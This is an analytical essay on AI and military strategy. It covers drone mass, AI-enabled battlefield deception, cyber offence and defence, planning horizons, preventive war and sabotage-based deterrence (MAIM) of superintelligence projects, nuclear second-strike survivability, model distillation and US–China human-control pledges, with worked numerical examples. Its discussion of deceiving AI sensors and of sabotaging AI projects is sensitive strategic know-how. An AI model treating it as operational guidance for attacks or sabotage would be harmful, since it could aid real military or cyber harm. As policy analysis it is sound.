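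Cheap drones do not necessarily favour the United States. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could help American forces defeat a major power that has more equipment. But that power can buy drones too, and under the square law the side with more has the advantage. According to Steckler, mass production in the United States would require replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements do not yet exist. Lower prices may not reduce spending either. The U.S. Army War College compares drones with coal in the nineteenth century, when more efficient engines increased demand for coal because people found new uses for the engines.

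### Why better sensors may not end confusion

Many strategists expect AI to make the battlefield transparent. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, describes a transparency that favours defence but could also tempt states to strike first. An army that has to gather ships or tanks for an assault has more to hide than one that is dug in.

The RAND team thinks confusion could persist or even increase. It describes "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead, and reveal some real forces to make the rest harder to interpret. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when RAND's *Military Deception* recalled the film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills American screens with nonexistent missiles. An article on the national security website War on the Rocks described "ambiguity-increasing"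 deception, meant to make the enemy's sensor data incomprehensible to both people and machines.

Suppose an army hides 4 missile launchers among 36 decoys and every enemy missile hits what it is aimed at. If the enemy can't tell launchers from decoys, it needs 40 missiles to be sure of destroying all the launchers. Software that rules out 90% of the decoys without rejecting a launcher reduces this to about 8. To force the enemy back to 40, the army would need 360 decoys. The army therefore needs ten more decoys for each extra missile the enemy has to fire, so adding decoys costs the army less than it costs the enemy only if a decoy costs less than a tenth as much as a missile.

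One of RAND's arguments for the hider is that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. This argument is weak by itself, because companies solve many NP-hard scheduling problems well enough, and arranging a convincing deception may be just as hard as seeing through it. The stronger argument is that no amount of reasoning can recover information that the sensors never collected.

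The practical evidence is mixed. Steckler describes American marines who fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and says China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms. The camera used narrow image recognition, and a reasoning model might have flagged a moving box as suspicious. But a reasoning model could also help the side that is hiding, by keeping hundreds of false radio messages consistent with the positions of its decoys. The two technologies are harder to separate in this contest than in the other three.

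### Who should decide

The RAND team thinks armies will keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local commanders choose how to achieve them, because the two levels know different things. A battalion commander may see that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that the neighbouring division is about to withdraw. Even a brilliant model at one level would need information from the other, so the team does not expect armies to use AI to direct every unit from one headquarters or to let each group of drones decide for itself.

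This reasoning is convincing when communications are poor, as they probably would be in a peer war. With a good connection, headquarters can see the bridge on the battalion's drone video, so it has much less reason to delegate. Headquarters will also have the better models, so senior officers may be tempted to take over decisions whenever the link works. If the enemy then cuts the link, the units in the field will have had little practice at deciding alone.

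In *Fighting with Data*, a study of AI in mission command, Pfaff expects commanders and their staffs to spend less time collecting information and more time judging what it means and how uncertain it is. He argues that a system's past performance is not enough to decide how far to trust it. That is especially true in a peer war, where the enemy will try to create conditions the system has never met.

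### Cleaner code and the years before it

Attackers in cyberspace have long had a basic advantage because they need only one usable flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. The RAND team thinks AI could start to reverse this, mainly by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws, which would leave attackers less to exploit and defenders less to repair.

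Attackers may still gain first, because a new model helps them find flaws as soon as they get it, while defenders have to repair or replace decades of accumulated software. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. If a system has *n* usable flaws and an attacker has an independent chance *p* of finding each one, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Stage | Usable flaws | Chance of finding each | Chance of getting in |
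|---|---|---|---|
| Before strong models | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Attackers have strong models | 100 | 5% | 99% |
| Defenders have removed four-fifths of the flaws | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Nearly all the software is clean | 2 | 5% | 10% |

In this example, defenders have to remove 80 of the 100 flaws to get back to where they started, and almost all their gains come after that.

The events of 2026 fit the second stage fairly well. OpenAI's newest models broke into AISI's hardest test network, while open-source maintainers fell far behind on fixing flaws. Grossman and Goldman add that smaller, specialised models found some of the same long-standing flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, so attackers may not need the best model. The damage has been less severe than these results might suggest, and the AI-assisted attacks British officials saw in the autumn exploited no new weaknesses.

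There is much less evidence for the later stages. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that a well-staffed organisation can fix flaws in its own product quickly. But AI also makes it easier to write more software. If new code has half as many flaws per line but there is three times as much of it, the total number of flaws rises by half. Researchers could test the RAND prediction by counting serious flaws in large systems several years after release, but the newest AI-written software is too recent for that.

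Even perfect code would leave some weaknesses. An employee can give away a password, and cleaner code does not fix the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. The RAND team itself warns that defensive AI creates a new target. An enemy who takes over a model that monitors a whole network can see or change everything the model can.

Armed forces will probably reach the last stage later than software companies because they have so much old equipment. A new drone with newly written software could be safer than the old warship that launches it.

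### Seeing one move further

To analyze the value of better models, Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge the consequences, given limited time, computing power and information. A trap is an attractive move that later turns out badly, and its depth is the number of decisions before it does. A planner whose horizon is shorter than the trap's depth sees only the move's benefits.

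Suppose Blue supplies an island garrison through a southern port at 100 truckloads a day. A northern port is closer to the troops, and Red has deliberately left it alone.

| Move | Side | Action | Truckloads a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | Switches to the northern port | 130 |
| 2 | Red | Does nothing | 130 |
| 3 | Blue | Moves its cranes and air defences north | 130 |
| 4 | Red | Mines the northern channel | 40, through the stripped southern port |

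A planner that looks up to three moves ahead finds an improvement of 30 truckloads a day, while one that looks four moves ahead finds the trap. If Red lays the mines after six days and Blue needs another two weeks to recover, the garrison receives 1,340 truckloads in 20 days, compared with 2,000 if Blue had stayed in the south. Extending Blue's horizon from one move to three would change nothing, but a fourth move would save 660 truckloads, which is what Pruet and colleagues mean by a jump.

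If Red loses the equivalent of 60 truckloads by leaving the northern port alone when Blue doesn't fall for the trap, the trap is still worth setting once its chance of success is above about 8%. A side that believes its enemy plans badly therefore has a reason to set many traps, even if most fail.

Keeping the southern port equipped while using the northern one would also have saved Blue. It would have received 2,180 truckloads despite the mines, more than if it had never moved. Experienced staffs keep reserves and second routes because they know they can't foresee everything. Such habits reduce the value of a longer horizon, though they tie up resources needlessly when no trap exists, and a clever enemy can plan around them.

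More computing power may also improve foresight less than expected. If each side has ten options at every move, a planner that checks every sequence must examine 10,000 to look four moves ahead and 100,000 to look five, so ten times the computing power adds only one move. A good reasoning model would ignore most of the options and look further ahead, but it would still have to predict what people would do. If each step of a forecast is right 80% of the time, a four-step forecast is right about 41% of the time and a ten-step forecast about 11%.

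Another War on the Rocks article objects more broadly that a campaign plan is only plausible under assumptions that may turn out to be false, and that more analysis can't determine which risks a commander should accept. This is a good reason to doubt very long plans, but it is less persuasive for supply routes, where planners can calculate many of the consequences. Researchers could directly measure how far ahead models can plan by hiding traps in war games that take effect a known number of moves later and recording which models avoid them, but no published test has done this with realistic military operations.

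### Whether armed forces can use what they have

All these analyses assume that armed forces will put better AI to use. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that adoption matters more than the technology, since a feast is useless to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's modernisation work, said Ukraine shows that forces must "adapt at speed and at scale" or die, according to the U.S. National Defense University (NDU).

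Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, gives a less dramatic example. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and did not settle on one until June 2025. He lists eight kinds of obstacle to military AI, including technical problems, factory capacity, culture, testing and oversight. His argument draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory that the speed of adoption depends on how much an organisation has to change as well as how much money it has.

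A war with China would remove many of these obstacles, because political leaders would provide money and accept risks. But Steckler thinks it might then be too late, because new factories take time to build and using large numbers of autonomous drones well would require different units, training and supply systems. He would keep some obstacles, including testing and human authority over the use of force, since soldiers who distrust a system will not use it.

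Grossman and Goldman argue that a "good enough" model in the right military system is worth more than a better one still in the laboratory. They imagine one side using frontier models to support its commanders and supply a distant war, while the other runs small models on a network of soldiers' mobile phones. They leave open which side would win. Another article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that competition depends on how widely a military uses a capability, and CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* warns that winning the AI race does not automatically bring military benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the same argument about society in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the effects will be felt only as fast as people and organisations change.

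Militaries can adopt AI quickly when it requires little change. Giving people a chatbot, for example, is much easier than reorganising a brigade around drones. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal AI service reached 1.7 million users within months, and that they had built 100,000 custom agents and processed more than 11 million documents. That is an average of only six or seven documents per user.

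How much adoption limits a military therefore depends on the task. Fielding thousands of drones involves factories, mechanics and new tactics, so organisation probably matters more than having the best model. A hacking team may need only a few dozen people and access to a computer. For that team, a "good enough" model may not exist, because a slightly weaker one can fail to break in at all. The objection is strongest for the contest over numbers, which depends least on reasoning models, and weakest for cyber attack, which depends on them most.

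## Arguments about deterrence and preventive attack

A government may act on fears about what a rival's models will soon be able to do, long before any army uses them. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. No state has gone to war over AI, so strategists reason from incentives and from the Cold War, and they reach very different conclusions.

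### When a weaker state might attack

The case for expecting preventive war has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could suddenly give one state the power to disarm or dominate its rivals.
2. A rival that sees this coming expects to lose more by waiting than by attacking.
3. The rival can still stop the AI project or seriously delay it.
4. The rival therefore attacks before the advantage arrives.

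Pruet and colleagues examine the second premise by considering two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. If the leader's gains come gradually, the weaker country loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If the leader gains a decisive advantage abruptly, waiting may leave the weaker country worse off than a war would.

They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows when the weaker state would expect to lose less by attacking than by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the leader gains dominance and uses it against the weaker state, *D* the damage that would do, *C* the harm the attack itself would bring on the weaker state, and *q* the chance that the attack stops the project. The expected loss is *pD* from waiting and *C* + (1 − *q*)*pD* from attacking, so an attack is tempting only when *qpD* is greater than *C*. This condition is easiest to meet when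 the attack is certain to work, because *pD* then only has to exceed *C*.

In the table, complete subjugation and nuclear war each count as a loss of 100. Attacking adds an expected loss of 30, with 10 from the fighting and 20 from a 20% chance of nuclear war. The attack works 80% of the time in every row except the last.

| What the weaker state expects | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking | Cheaper choice |
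|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains, with a 90% chance of losing 10 | 9 | 32 | Wait |
| Abrupt gains, with a 20% chance of losing 100 | 20 | 34 | Wait |
| Abrupt gains, with a 60% chance of losing 100 | 60 | 42 | Attack |
| The same, but the attack works only 40% of the time | 60 | 66 | Wait |

If the chance of nuclear war were 50% instead of 20%, the loss from attacking in the third row would be 72, and the weaker state would do better to wait. A nuclear force that can survive an attack therefore helps protect a country's data centres as well as its cities.

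The weaker state's beliefs matter as much as the facts. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a rival may doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to threaten another country's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders think each of these three claims has an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is then about 51%, well above the 37.5% at which attacking becomes the better choice in the example. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure, to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 32%. Reassurance can therefore work without removing all doubt. It is still difficult, because a promise made today may mean little once the United States has overwhelming power, and a later president may have different aims.

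*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a large project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his co-authors think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

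China's leaders may not share the fear on which the argument depends. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American projects closely, but says that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical, *p* stays low. Even Western researchers differ widely in their estimates of the risk of preventive attack. RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, lists factors that affect the risk, and Patell and Guest place Burdette among those who consider preventive war least likely.

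*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply a higher risk of war between great powers. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive therefore has a harder time dismissing the risk of war.

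### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, accept much of this reasoning but see a way to avoid war. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The argument goes like this:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others.
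2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back.
3. The rivals can detect and sabotage such a project before it is finished.
4. Each state can therefore deter the others from a bid for sole control by threatening sabotage.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would stop a rival's project before it succeeded.

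Critics doubt the third premise most. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025 even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. Development is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spies might also raise a false alarm if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service.

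Even fairly good analysts could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the United States watches 20 large Chinese projects, one of which is dangerous. If its analysts recognise a dangerous project 90% of the time and mistake a harmless one for dangerous 10% of the time, they will raise on average 1.9 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and other ways of checking what data centres do, and expect the move from automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to act. They are right that poor visibility is dangerous even without MAIM, but a government that has prepared and announced a policy of sabotage is probably more likely to act on a false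 alarm than one that hasn't.

A second dispute is about red lines, the activities that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks suggests drawing one at a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objects that this line leaves almost no margin for error and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Rivals would also need inspections to see whether anyone had crossed the line, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them.

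Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold is. The example is of limited help because everybody would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a gradual rise in the share of a company's research that AI does is much harder to see. The two sides could honestly disagree about whether anything had happened.

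It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also restart a damaged model from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. A delay may still be valuable if it gives time to negotiate, but it may not deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. Other critics, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage, so it has little reason to stop.

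Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that once projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would discourage states from hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This conflicts with the need to prevent theft, because many of the defences that keep out saboteurs also keep out spies who want to copy the model. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state that hardens its project anyway has shown its hostile intent, but a rival could easily mistake ordinary security for a sign of such intent.

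MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that states will try to sabotage one another than as a plan for keeping the peace. RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that need fewer threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would lower *q* in the earlier calculation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which would also lower *p*.

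### Whether nuclear forces could still retaliate

A nuclear power is safe from a disarming attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to hit back. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this second-strike capability because they are hard to find. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that advanced AI could find and destroy these weapons, or make a missile defence good enough to stop the few that remained. AI might speed up research on undersea sensing, for example, and an attacker could also use it to predict where each launcher would be from satellite images, intercepted signals and maintenance records.

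In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a disarming first strike possible. A defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use other means of delivery. The attacker would have to defeat all of these at once with a plan it could never test in the real world.

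The numbers support Fearon's argument when the defender has many weapons. The next table shows the chance that an attacker destroys every launcher if each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still miss at least one almost two times in three, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. A small nuclear force is much more vulnerable. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but one discovery that made every submarine visible, or one flaw in the system that sends launch orders, could let an attacker disable most of a force at once.

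A model might estimate that an attacker's plan has a 99% chance of success against each launcher. The attacker's leaders would have no good way to check that figure, since a simulation contains only the decoys and procedures their side knows about. This should make a rational leader very cautious. RAND argues that deception can keep a battlefield confusing, which also supports caution.

But a state that doubts its second strike may act before it has proof that its forces are vulnerable. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, even if they are wrong. They might put missiles on higher alert or plan to fire as soon as sensors report an attack. Such measures make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of a launch on a false alarm. On the evidence so far, AI seems more likely to weaken confidence in second-strike forces than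 to make a successful disarming strike possible.

### Less time to correct mistakes

Faster analysis can speed up both an attack and the response to it. If each side expects the other to act within minutes, leaders may hand more decisions to software and have less time to notice its errors. Rendall and colleagues worry that these could include decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system automated part of such a decision, and a weaker state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want a similar system.

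Software could also make mistakes that people would avoid. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI built to assume that its opponents are purely rational might have made errors in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials did not make.

Better analysis can also prevent a war that starts through misunderstanding. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. She thinks a faster, more open race could shorten that period, and advanced AI could then improve prediction and reduce misreadings. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which states are unlikely to offer if they think they are competing for survival. Pruet and colleagues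 add that better analysis can be dangerous if it convinces a government that it would win a war.

The value of faster analysis may depend on how leaders use the time it saves. Suppose a warning gives a president 20 minutes to respond and the staff need 12 to check it. A model that does the checking in 2 minutes leaves 18 for deliberation instead of 8. If the enemy's models shorten the warning to 10 minutes, the president again has only 8, but without the model the staff could not finish checking in time. Each side therefore has a reason to adopt faster systems, even if both would be safer with more time.

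A military could preserve some of the benefit by using models to check warnings but not to recommend a response. It could also protect its forces and leaders well enough that nobody has to decide on a response within minutes. That protection is expensive, but it addresses the cause of the time pressure.

### How long a lead lasts

A lead in AI is less frightening to rivals if it is temporary. Rivals can shorten it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, without needing its weights. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests for this purpose.

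Elbaum, a computer scientist, thinks distillation probably explains much of China's progress, because the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China about 15%. On one public ranking, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. This evidence is indirect, since Chinese developers have also found better training methods of their own. Elbaum also compares the $600 a Stanford team spent to produce a model that followed instructions well with the $82,000 spent to train Meta's Llama. This comparison understates the cost of copying, because the team started from Llama and the $600 paid only for the last step.

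Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so an unreleased model may stay ahead for longer, unless someone steals it. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI companies and negotiate exclusive access to important new models before the public gets them. The government would pay the companies for lost revenue. A recent executive order already provides for a voluntary arrangement that gives the federal government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before release.

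The value of this head start depends on how quickly each military can use a model. The lead in actual use is

early access + the rival's time to catch up + the rival's time to install the model − one's own time to install it.

If China needs five months to match a released model and the PLA needs two more to install its version, while the Pentagon needs six months to install the original, the American lead is one month. Thirty days of early access would extend the lead to two months. Cutting the Pentagon's installation time to three months would extend it to four, even without early access. Elbaum also wants faster installation, and the example suggests that it should take priority over early access.

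Critics object that a rival can start copying a model within days of its public release. Elbaum answers that American companies release new models every four to six months, so the next one would be ready by the time the rival had copied the last. This answer holds only if the military can keep up with that schedule.

Reserving a model for the military would also leave ports, power companies and allies waiting for help repairing their software. Elbaum cites Project Glasswing as a precedent for releasing a model in stages, but Glasswing gave early access to organisations that repair widely used software.

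Secrecy could also make a rival more afraid. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI companies and finds that a longer delay between developing a capability and revealing it lets a company build a bigger lead before others can respond. This makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. The model concerns companies, but the same logic could apply to governments. If Beijing knew that the Pentagon regularly received models months before anyone else, it would have more reason to suspect a hidden breakthrough. In contrast, a state that expects to catch up within months by copying its rival's models has less reason to risk a war.

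### Promises of human control

In Lima in November 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of the meeting. The commitment did not cover conventional weapons or software used to advise leaders.

Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained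 that agreement. Bessent's claim is therefore best treated as an American official's description of a conversation.

Neither government could easily check the other's compliance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as special hardware or digital watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. These standards might show which systems belong to an army, but not who makes the decisions.

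Each side could show the other that launching a nuclear weapon physically requires people to act, for example by turning separate keys. This would prove little about the software that warns those people of an attack. With conventional weapons, an officer who approves each target after only a few seconds still counts as involved in the decision, so inspectors would need records of how long officers took and how often they rejected the software's recommendations. No military would willingly show these records to an enemy, who could learn from them how to overwhelm its staff.

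The two promises also differ in how much each side gains by breaking them. Presidents have little wish to let software start a nuclear war, so they have some reason of their own to keep the 2024 commitment as long as they trust their forces to survive a first strike. In air defence, a commander who waits for human approval may lose a ship to a missile that is seconds away, so both militaries would be under strong pressure to relax the broader promise in the first hours of a war.
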